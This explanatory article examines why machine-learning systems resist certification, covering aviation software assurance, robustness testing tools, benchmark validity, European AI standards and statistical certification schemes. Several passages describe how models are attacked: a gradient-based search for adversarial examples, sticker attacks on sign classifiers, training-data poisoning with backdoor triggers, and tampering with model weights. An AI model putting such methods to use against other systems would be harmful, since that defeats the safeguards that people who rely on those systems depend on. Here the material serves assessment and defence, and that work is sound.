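# Why machine-learning systems are hard to certify before deployment

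## What a certificate promises and what a learned model lacks

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Lifts, medical devices and airliners all go through some version of it before the public relies on them. Existing certification schemes suit machine learning poorly, because a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than a programmer's instructions. Engineers in aviation, rail, car making and computer security have argued since the late 2010s about how serious this problem is and what to do about it.

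Certification is one form of conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets a law or a standard. *Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes testing as determining some characteristic of a product, usually in a laboratory, and inspection as regular checking, as with fire extinguishers. Certification goes further, because a third party assures in writing that the product meets specific requirements. The maker applies to a certification body, which decides, often on evidence that a separate laboratory has gathered. An accreditation body checks the certification body. Customers, governments and consumers rely on the result, and ISO says the process is valuable because an impartial and competent demonstration creates trust. That trust therefore depends heavily on the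 assessor, the person or body that examines the evidence and decides whether the requirements are met.

According to *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023), a certificate under existing software schemes must specify three things: a property, such as confidentiality, a target that is supposed to have the property, and a procedure for collecting evidence that it does. If any of the three is vague, it is unclear what the certificate promises.

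*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and others, describes how certification differs between industries. A new car model must meet national and international norms before it goes on sale, but nobody certifies its individual pieces of equipment, and car makers follow the main standard for electronic safety voluntarily. European rail equipment needs an independent safety assessment before approval. The example used here is aviation, which has the most instructive rules on software.

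### How aircraft software earns approval

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases the European requirement as saying that aircraft systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. Because this rule is so broad, developers need an agreed way to comply with it, and for software, European and US authorities accept an industry standard, DO-178C. Developers first grade each piece of software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level E (no effect on safety) to Level A (catastrophic). The level determines how many objectives the software must satisfy, with 26 for Level D and 71 for Level A. For 30 of the 71, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

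Much of that work is tracing. Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a line of code that checks height and gear. The developer records links in both directions between the requirement and that line, and from both to the tests that exercise them. An assessor can pick any line in the program and ask which requirement it serves.

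The developer then measures how much of the code the tests ran. At Level C every statement must run at least once, and one test in which the warning sounds is enough. At Level B every decision must also come out both true and false, so the developer adds a test in which the warning stays silent. At Level A the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: low with the gear up (warning), low with the gear down (silence), and high with the gear up (silence).

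Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that these coverage figures are a check on the tests, although people often mistake them for a kind of testing. If a line of code has never run after the developer has tested every requirement, then either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement. Code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended.

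DO-178C is concerned with correctness, meaning that the software satisfies its requirements. As Holloway points out, correctness amounts to safety only if the requirements already include everything that safety needs, and a separate process has to make sure they do. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), prepared for the US aviation regulator, reconstructs the standard's unstated argument. Its first observation about whether that argument is adequate is that it relies on a separate safety process, and its second is that it relies on system requirements. Assuming that the requirements are complete is reasonable for a gear warning, since engineers can write down when it should sound.

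### What training produces

Vidot and colleagues use the example of a detector that finds runways in pictures from an aircraft's camera. Nobody can write down what every runway looks like in every light and weather through every slightly faulty lens. Developers instead collect pictures, perhaps millions, and label each with the right answer.

They also choose a model, a long formula f with adjustable numbers called weights. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. A second formula, the loss, measures how far an answer is from the label. A training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats this over the pictures many thousands of times. The developers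 then freeze the weights and test the model on pictures they had held back.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "runways have parallel edges", and changing one may slightly shift the answers on many pictures. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, describes ordinary software as deductive, because programmers write the rules down, and machine learning as inductive, because training produces the rules from data.

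An assessor cannot trace a requirement, such as detecting runways in light rain, to particular weights in the network, or trace a weight back to a requirement. The program that runs the network is still ordinary code that an assessor can trace, but it consists of little more than loops that multiply and add. A few images will exercise nearly every statement in it and send nearly every branch both ways. Coverage would be close to perfect, but it would be about as high for an untrained network with random weights.

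The premise about complete requirements also fails. The pictures replace a written specification (a statement, precise enough to test, of what a system must and must not do), so the developer has to declare an application domain, meaning the conditions and the population of inputs for which the performance is claimed, and then show that the pictures represent it. That is a different kind of evidence from a link between a sentence in a specification and a line of code. Any trained model can also go wrong without a bug in its code, in each of three ways that Delseny and colleagues list. The chosen type of formula may be unable to express the right function, the training examples are only a sample and may mislead, and the training program may settle on weights that are not the best available.

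Regulators see the problem in much the same way. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* traces the difficulty to systems that gain their capability "by learning rather than design". Vidot and colleagues expected no change to the European regulation itself, at least for models that stop learning before installation. The aircraft must still do what it is meant to do in all foreseeable conditions. But they found that the standards lacked a method for demonstrating this for a trained component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since begun to fill that gap. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its 2026 paper for aviation authorities describes the evidence it has in mind, which includes robustness testing, checks that the data are representative, and performance monitoring,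 all within a declared operational domain.

Most of this literature addresses the easy case. Vidot's group and Delseny's group both consider only models that are trained once on labelled examples and then frozen. A system that keeps learning in service, or a general-purpose language model whose users may type anything, is even harder to certify than the runway detector, which has a bounded task.

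### Accidents and attacks

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs differ from those expected, by accident or by design. Delseny and colleagues distinguish global robustness, the ability to do the intended job in the presence of abnormal or unknown inputs, from local robustness, the degree to which similar inputs get equivalent responses. A model can have high local robustness around the pictures somebody checked and still fail on a kind of picture nobody thought of.

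The most common accidental cause of trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was built and tested on and those it receives in use. For example, a runway detector trained on summer pictures may be used in snow, or a new camera may render colours differently. An operator can at least try to estimate how often the new conditions will occur.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. The usual definition is a search problem. Given an input x with correct label y, find the change δ that does the following:

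maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, L is the loss, the bars denote the size of the change δ, and ε is the largest size allowed. For a picture, a common choice is to let no pixel's brightness change by more than ε. If the best δ makes the model give a wrong answer, then x + δ is an adversarial example. The standard example is a photograph of a stop sign that a classifier labels as a speed limit sign after a change too faint for a person to notice.

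An attacker who has the weights can search with the same mathematics as training. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on a fixed picture. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, pulling the result back within the limit ε after each step. (An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.) An attacker without the weights can send the model many queries, or craft the example on another model, since such examples often carry over. Failing to find a bad δ with these searches does not prove that none exists.

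Any claim that a system can withstand attack therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can change. For models that classify or predict, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists three attacker goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: making the system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker can do little more than use it as a customer would. NIST acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong, and researchers adopt them to see how a system performs in the worst case.

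What the attacker can change matters just as much to an assessor, because it determines where to look. An attack on inputs alters what the model receives in use, without changing the model itself. Black and white stickers on a real road sign have fooled a sign classifier in this way. The stickers are plainly visible, so the small-ε definition does not cover this example. In an earlier attack, called poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to the training set so that the finished model misbehaves, either in general or only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor). An attacker may also change the weights in the model file directly, or hide malicious code in a model that other people will download and build on. Language models can be attacked at similar points, with text in place of pictures, but there is no obvious ε for a sentence, because one added word can reverse its meaning.

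Evidence about one entry point reveals little about the others. Anisetti and colleagues tested their certification scheme on a program that detects malicious software from measurements of a computer's performance. They searched its training set for poisoned samples and found none, so an assessor who examined only the data would have had no objection. But its training had included neither of the two hardening techniques they were looking for. They then altered the measurements from malicious programs and ran the detector on them. It had to detect 95 per cent to pass, and it detected none.

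Accidental failures and attacks also have to be assessed differently. Suppose a detector errs on one input in a million. In ordinary use, an operator can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. But an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time, and the rate then no longer describes how often the detector will fail. A buyer who wants to use a learned model for security work needs both kinds of assessment, but the literature tends to cover only one. Delseny and colleagues exclude cybersecurity from their white paper, and Tambon and colleagues leave security threats out of their review on the ground that all systems face them. NIST excludes failures that arise without an adversary from its taxonomy.

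### Two meanings of "certified"

Machine-learning researchers cause confusion by using the word "certified" for something that involves no certification body. They say a model has certified robustness at an input x if there is a mathematical guarantee that its output stays the same within a stated range around x, typically for every input x + δ with δ of size at most ε. NIST uses the word in this sense when it counts "certified techniques" among the promising defences against altered inputs. The guarantee covers only the stated range. It does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not apply to the stickers.

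A model may have such a guarantee without any review by an outside body. Products can also be certified without a theorem, as aircraft software normally is. Delseny and colleagues use "certification" in a broad sense that does not require an external authority. The difference between a guarantee and a certificate matters most when a seller describes a product as certified and the buyer takes this as a promise about the whole product in use.

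### Five answers

People who accept that the old evidence does not fit propose five main replacements. The most sceptical say certification is premature, because until common tools and standards for testing exist, a certificate would only make an opinion look authoritative. Statisticians are more likely to propose declaring the application domain, drawing test cases from it at random, and certifying an error rate with a stated margin. Others want a mathematical proof that the model meets a precisely written property for every input in some range. A fourth group would audit how the developer worked, from data collection onwards, rather than examine the weights. They would also require a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A fifth group would rely less on the model by restricting what it may do and adding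 a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model in use and blocks or overrides it when it crosses set limits.

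## The argument that robustness is unknown and trust is subjective

People who call certification premature need not think that learned systems perform badly. They object that nobody has good enough evidence to certify them. Stated as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Developers and assessors share few tools for testing learned models, and they have agreed on almost no thresholds that a model must reach. Products therefore go through different tests, or through none.
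2. Without a common test and threshold, an outsider cannot tell how a product will perform when its inputs differ from those its maker tried. Its robustness is unknown.
3. Buyers who cannot judge robustness from evidence fall back on the maker's reputation, a demonstration or an expert's opinion. Their trust is subjective.
4. In security work, an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests missed. One such input may be enough, so good results elsewhere do not make up for it.

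The sceptic concludes that a certificate issued today would be an assessor's opinion presented as a finding. It would be least useful for security, even though that may be where buyers most want certification.

In this argument, robustness is unknown to the buyer and the assessor, though it may be high, and the maker may know it well from years of testing. Trust is subjective in the sense that two competent buyers can read the same documents and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. Suppose one firm reports that its runway detector finds 94 per cent of runways in simulated fog, and a rival reports 88 per cent when an attacker may alter every pixel by up to 2 per cent. Both figures may be accurate, but a buyer cannot tell from them which detector is more robust.

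The first three premises form a chain, so the argument weakens if shared tools and thresholds exist. The fourth does not depend on the others and applies even to a product that has passed every available test.

### What the test tools measure

The claim that there are few shared tools is out of date, at least for models that classify images. IBM researchers released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library, in 2018. It contains attacks that alter a model's inputs, poison its training data, copy the model by querying it, or extract private facts about the people in its training data. It also contains defences against these attacks.

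To test a classifier against altered inputs, the user connects the model to the library, chooses an attack and sets ε, the largest change allowed. The library searches for a harmful change to each test picture. The user then counts how many pictures the model still gets right:

robust accuracy = pictures still classified correctly after the attack ÷ all pictures tested

A search can miss a harmful change, so the true worst-case accuracy on those pictures is at most the measured one. A weak attack, or a strong one that stops early, yields a higher measured accuracy. Two laboratories can therefore use the same library on the same model and report different results. The user chooses the attack, ε and the acceptable accuracy. The library also tests only the model, so the result does not reflect a camera, a human operator or a backup system in the finished product.

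The US Department of Defense has funded the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme to build test software that the whole department can use. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the contractors, attributes JATIC to "quite fragmented" testing in the department, where separate programmes built their own tools with little assurance that these were mature or would work together. This is close to the sceptic's first premise, although Kitware has an interest in describing the problem it is paid to solve.

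IBM's contribution to JATIC is HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It offers a vetted selection of the toolbox's attacks for image classifiers and object detectors, through an interface that other JATIC tools share. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit covers accidental changes. It alters pictures to imitate a particular sensor, so that a tester can see how a model would perform with a different camera. A second Kitware tool highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the model's answer. Kitware describes both tools as focused on computer vision and makes them freely available. With these tools, two Pentagon offices can run the same test, but each still has to decide what result is good enough for its mission.

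Test suites for language models have multiplied too. Garak, a free scanner from Nvidia, sends a model large numbers of known attack prompts and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, standardises how tests run but lets evaluators write their own.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, came closer to a common standard in December 2024 with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots. It wrote about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and suicide, and keeps half of them secret so that developers cannot train on them. Automatic evaluators count the replies that break a written policy, and chatbots receive one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". A chatbot earns "good" if its replies break the policy 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as those of a reference system built from openly available models. Because this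 shared threshold is mostly relative, a hospital would still have to work out whether a chatbot graded "good" is safe enough for its patients. AILuminate's first version tested only single prompts, which leaves out long conversations and software agents that take actions on a user's behalf.

### Whether the tests measure what they name

A shared test helps only if its score reflects the quality it claims to measure, which researchers call construct validity. An arithmetic test written in difficult English, for example, partly measures reading ability.

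*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the papers behind 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, the tasks used to measure it, the scoring method and the paper's conclusions.

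About half of the benchmarks aimed at abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without defining them clearly. In some, the task mixed the quality of interest with something else, as when a model solves a logic puzzle but loses the mark because it used the wrong format. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. That omission is easy to illustrate. Suppose model A gets 82 per cent on a random sample of 500 questions and model B gets 80 per cent on another. The standard error of the difference is

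√(0.82 × 0.18 / 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. A gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance, yet a ranking would put A first.

The review supports the sceptic more than the number of available tools would suggest, because "safety" and "robustness" are among the abstract qualities that are hard to define. But it is limited as evidence about certification, because it covered research benchmarks, which academics often build to compare models. An assessor's test for a single product can be much narrower, and "finds the runway in light rain" is easier to define than "reasons well". The reviewers also thought the faults could be fixed. Their eight recommendations include defining the quality first, sampling tasks that represent it, and checking whether test questions have leaked into the training data.

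### What the technical standards fix

An industry usually turns a collection of tools into a common test by writing a standard. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is the main international effort to do this for the robustness of neural networks. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls Part 1, an overview of methods, highly generic. Part 2, from 2023, covers mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods and comes closest to a procedure that a test laboratory could follow. The December 2025 draft, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes the work in some detail.

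Under the draft, the developer first describes the intended domain and the disturbances the model should withstand, such as changes in lighting. The developer then chooses a measure and a threshold and justifies both in writing. The tests should cover each disturbance separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations of them. One measure is the drop in performance:

drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in disturbed conditions

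The model counts as robust if the drop is smaller than the threshold. Another measure is the share of individual checks that fail. For example, a tester might swap neighbouring letters in a sentence, to imitate typing errors, and see whether the model's output changes. A third measure is the estimated probability that the model will violate a stated property. The tester compares this probability with a critical value.

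The draft contains no numerical pass marks. The developer must set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice. A developer who sets none at the outset may do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", and so may see how well the model performs before choosing the threshold. The written justification offers some protection against abuse if someone independent reads it.

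Even a fixed threshold for the drop in performance could mislead. Suppose detector A finds 97 per cent of runways in clear weather and 90 per cent in fog, while detector B finds 80 and 76 per cent. With a threshold of 5 points, B passes and A fails, although A is better in both conditions. A sensible standard for a particular use would also need a minimum level of performance, which the general draft leaves to people who know that use.

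The draft gives the least detail on deliberate attacks. Its clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. The tester counts the inputs that the model misclassifies after changes no larger than a fixed maximum, ε, and may produce those changes with methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) or Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). FGSM searches for a harmful change in a single step, while PGD takes many steps and is usually much stronger. The clause does not specify ε, the number of steps or what the attacker knows, so a maker could report a result from the weaker attack and still comply. By mid-2026 ISO listed the document as a draft on which voting had closed, so the wording may still change.

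The American effort is even more general. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a proposed standard on the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, which the institute planned to draft and then hand to the usual international committees. The standard would settle vocabulary and help organisations choose methods suited to their case. It would avoid technical detail, because the field "is developing too rapidly" for standardisation at that level. NIST concedes several of the sceptic's points in the same document. Some objectives are too vague to turn into testable criteria, some cannot be evaluated as rigorously as high assurance would need, and certain characteristics of systems built on large language models are probably impossible to establish with complete certainty. NIST therefore tells the recipients of test results to expect probabilities. That is reasonable, but a buyer still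 needs to know which probability is acceptable.

### Europe's missing standards

The gap has had legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education or medical devices, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for this and leaves the detail to technical standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write these standards in ten areas, with robustness and cybersecurity listed separately.

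The robustness standard has fallen furthest behind. It was due to form part of the draft standard prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, still carries that title, but its summary now describes a document about transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists Part 2 under the title "Transparency". Robustness has moved to a new Part 5, which DIN lists as starting on 4 August 2026. That project is only four months old, though the committee may be able to reuse earlier drafting. The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, names prEN 18229-2 as a key reference under its old title.

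The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), draft standard prEN 18282, went out for comment in May, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German consultation. The draft covers poisoned data, poisoned models, altered inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model itself. For each, it lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. Its chapter on testing has headings for the attacker's assumed knowledge, combined tests by a team playing the attacker, and acceptance criteria.

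According to its scope, the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, which would answer part of the sceptic's case. But two of its stated principles limit how much a buyer can infer from compliance. First, a provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. Second, the draft offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, though no security standard could. The first limit matters more to an assessor, who may have to compare two products whose makers justified different substitutes. A separate document, SIST's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), is already a published European standard, but as its title indicates, it sets only a baseline.

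The standards bodies knew they were late. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure", which lets them publish a standard without a separate final vote if the consultation on it goes well. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation and governance. Smith, who chairs a consortium concerned with AI quality, saw a conflict between meeting the deadline and getting the technical content right.

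The legislators then postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. High-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery, has until August 2028. Stand-alone systems must still meet the duties on risk management, data and human oversight once the new deadline arrives, and the rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

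Missing standards were a large part of the reason for the delay. When the European Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Commission cited the standards' late arrival and wanted to link the start of the obligations to the availability of standards and other guidance, with the December and August dates as the latest possible. The proposal was also part of a wider package to lighten the burden of EU digital law, so the standards were probably not the only motive. Still, the delay is good evidence for the first premise, because a legislature had written "robustness" into law and then found that companies had no agreed way to demonstrate it.

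Speeding up the work also has drawbacks. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these texts (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If few people can see how a committee arrived at a threshold, a sceptic may fairly call it an opinion too.

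### Plenty of tools, few pass marks

The best reply to the sceptic partly accepts the first premise, though many test methods now exist. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from a European standards body, catalogues them. They include systematically altering a model's inputs, comparing several models on the same input, and many attacks for testers with full knowledge of the model. On this view, buyers still lack an agreed standard for which tests a given kind of product must undergo and what score it must reach.

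If that is right, the second premise needs rewording, because an assessor can know a product's robustness relative to a stated test, much as an engineer knows a beam's strength under a stated load. The third premise also becomes narrower, because the buyer no longer has to guess how the detector performs in fog and only has to decide whether 90 per cent is enough. That decision still takes judgement, but so did writing the standards that work. Committees decided which objectives aircraft software must meet at each level, and their list is useful because everyone in the industry uses the same one.

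Tamponi and colleagues give a reason beyond the field's youth for why agreement has been slow. A claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. A filter that selects safe videos for children should above all block harmful ones, even if it also rejects some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may prefer the opposite balance and accept false alarms. Protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. A single pass mark for all these uses would be arbitrary, even if many experts endorsed it.

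They therefore propose general standards for terms and principles, with further standards for each sector that identify its particular risks. They also propose a repository of methods and benchmarks that developers could add to as techniques change, which would answer the complaint that fixed standards go out of date. A developer could still pick the easiest test in the repository, so someone in each sector would have to make particular tests compulsory.

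The sceptic can accept all this and still object that pass marks are coming too early. Once a score decides whether a product may be sold, developers have a strong reason to raise the score, and the validity review suggests that many scores are only loosely related to the quality that matters. A bad pass mark could also make buyers less careful than they would be without one. This is a good argument against a universal robustness grade for language models, but a weaker one against narrow marks for bounded tasks, where a laboratory can compare test results with what happens in use and the committee can revise the mark.

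Better pass marks do much less to address the fourth premise, because an attacker can study the published test before choosing what to send. A product that withstands every attack in a standard may still fail against one designed to defeat its particular defences.

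## Certifying by statistical testing in a declared domain

A common pass mark may be unnecessary if each product has its own well-justified one. TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has developed this idea since 2019 with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. They compare the task to a drug trial, which measures how a random sample of patients responds to the drug. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) want assessors to measure learned models in the same way. The developer must first define the application domain precisely enough to allow random sampling, and set minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis. The assessor then tests those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

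Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, limited the first version of the scheme to low-risk products trained on labelled examples. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the second edition, which also covers secure software development, ethics and data privacy. A certificate under the scheme states that a system meets TÜV Austria's own catalogue of requirements. They note that the scheme is not accredited and does not count as the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. The accredited schemes they knew of looked mainly at management practices.

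TRUSTIFAI, the partners' joint company, was less reserved in a September press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). It told companies that they did not need to wait for finished standards because independent certification was already available, though it has an interest in selling that service. Schweighofer and colleagues list many mistakes that auditors found in real products, but they give no figures on how certified products performed afterwards, which would be the best evidence that the scheme works.

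### Declaring the domain

A domain definition under the scheme specifies how inputs arise in practice, which technical conditions they must satisfy, and how to draw a random sample of them. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts from one type of machine. The definition would specify where the machines operate, which sizes and colours of part it covers, and what resolution the photographs need. A factory owner could then check whether her machine falls inside the domain.

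The sampling method determines what a score means. Suppose that 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red, and that the model judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. It scores about 80 per cent on a simple random sample and 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but a buyer needs to know how the tester chose the parts, because the model would misjudge every part for a buyer who uses only red ones.

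A recipe in words can be interpreted in different ways. Schweighofer and colleagues follow product-liability law and interpret it as an average informed user would. This should work well for painted parts from a known machine. It works less well for the runway detector, because two experienced pilots may disagree about where light rain ends. It hardly works at all for a general-purpose language model, since nobody can say what a random sample of all future requests would look like. Schweighofer and colleagues leave models without a specific intended use to future work.

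Developers often make mistakes at this stage. One typical mistake the auditors list is training and testing a product only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when the maker plans to sell it throughout Europe. Some developers had also trained and tested on images filtered to imitate certain operating conditions, instead of collecting pictures in those conditions.

### Deriving the minimum from the risk

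According to Nessler and colleagues, a risk analyst in most engineering takes the likelihood of a failure as given. For a learned model, they have the analyst set the highest acceptable rate for each harmful error, and the developer has to produce a model that meets those targets.

Suppose pilots must abandon a landing whenever the runway detector misses the runway, and the airline will accept this once in 1,000 approaches. The model must then find the runway in at least 99.9 per cent of approaches. Reporting a runway where there is none is more dangerous, so that error needs its own, stricter limit. The developer may also need separate minimums for night landings or particular airports, because a model can perform well on average but badly in one group.

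This partly answers the complaint about missing pass marks, but it leaves open who should choose the acceptable risk. Schweighofer and colleagues base the strictness of the test on the risk the developers are "willing to bear", but the passengers bear most of that risk and might choose differently.

### Testing against the minimum

Suppose the required accuracy is 0.90 and the model classifies 94 of 100 random samples correctly. The assessor starts by presuming that the model is inadequate, and calculates how often a model with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90 would do this well by luck:

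P(94 or more correct) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(100 − k), summed from k = 94 to 100, ≈ 0.117

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 100. The result, called the p-value, is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the model fails. If the model instead gets 188 out of 200 right, its score is still 94 per cent, but the p-value falls to 0.032 and the model passes.

The developer bears the burden of proof, which is harder to meet with a small sample. A model needs 96 correct answers out of 100 to pass, so one with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would fail about 72 times in 100, even though it exceeds the minimum. With 200 samples it would still fail about 42 times in 100. A developer can improve these odds by paying for more samples, each of which needs a reliable label.

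Testing several requirements raises the chance of at least one false pass. Each test at the 5 per cent level has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that should fail. If a model narrowly misses ten requirements and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. Ten tests would each use a limit of 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5 per cent. This makes each test much harder to pass. Even with only two requirements, the limit drops to 0.025, and 188 out of 200 is no longer enough.

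The correction is stricter than necessary for an all-or-nothing certificate. If a product must pass all ten tests but misses one requirement, it can get the certificate only if the test for that requirement wrongly passes it, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. The correction matters when a certificate lists each requirement separately as met.

Assessors also need to correct for repeated attempts. A model just below the minimum has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing each fresh test, so over five attempts its chance of passing at least once is up to 23 per cent. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a certified model, because the old result applies only to the old weights. One method that Schweighofer and colleagues recommend, the fallback procedure, divides the 5 per cent between versions in advance. For example, the assessor might allot 3 percentage points to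 version one and 2 to version two. Version two then faces a 5 per cent limit if version one passes, because the 3 points carry over, and a 2 per cent limit if version one fails.

### Keeping the samples independent

This arithmetic assumes that the developer had no information about the test samples during training. If such information does influence training, which engineers call data leakage, the score is too high, often without anyone intending to cheat.

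Schweighofer and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Rajpurkar trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The data consisted of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four per patient. The first version of the work split the images at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. Many patients therefore had images in both groups, so during testing the model could use features of their bodies that it had memorised in training. A hospital needs a model that works on patients who were not in the training data. Later versions of the work kept each patient's images in one group, and performance fell.

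Other leaks are harder to spot. Neighbouring frames of one video may end up in both the training and test sets. A developer may rescale all the data using an average that includes the test samples. If the recordings of each bird species come from a different website, a model for identifying birds by their calls may learn to recognise the audio format instead. Test recordings from the same websites would not reveal this fault.

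Nessler and colleagues conclude that an assessor should draw the test samples after training, and they reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once money depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that knowledge of it has influenced the training. The shared benchmark repositories that other researchers propose have the same problem. Fresh samples avoid this problem, but the assessor has to collect and label a new set for every product and perhaps for every version.

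The Linz group has become more cautious about how much the test can establish. In 2023 Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms held that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one "exclusively" in how precisely its makers defined the domain and whether they tested the system statistically in that domain. Two years later all three co-wrote the white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues, which calls it an illusion that performance tests alone could settle the risks of a complex system. The auditors now also examine how the developer collected data, trained the model and plans to monitor it, partly because they cannot trust the test result otherwise.

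### Three divided by n

An accuracy of 90 per cent is easy to test. Much rarer failures are the hard case, even when the test goes perfectly. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the upper bound on p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most 1 per cent of inputs. If it fails one of the 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The rule applies only to inputs drawn at random, not to those an attacker chooses.

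*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent confidence level means a failure-free record this long would occur at most 5 per cent of the time if the true failure rate were above the bound. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound.

For critical aircraft systems, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, an assessor would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries. The requirement is reasonable for a large fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that if a system only just met it,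 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

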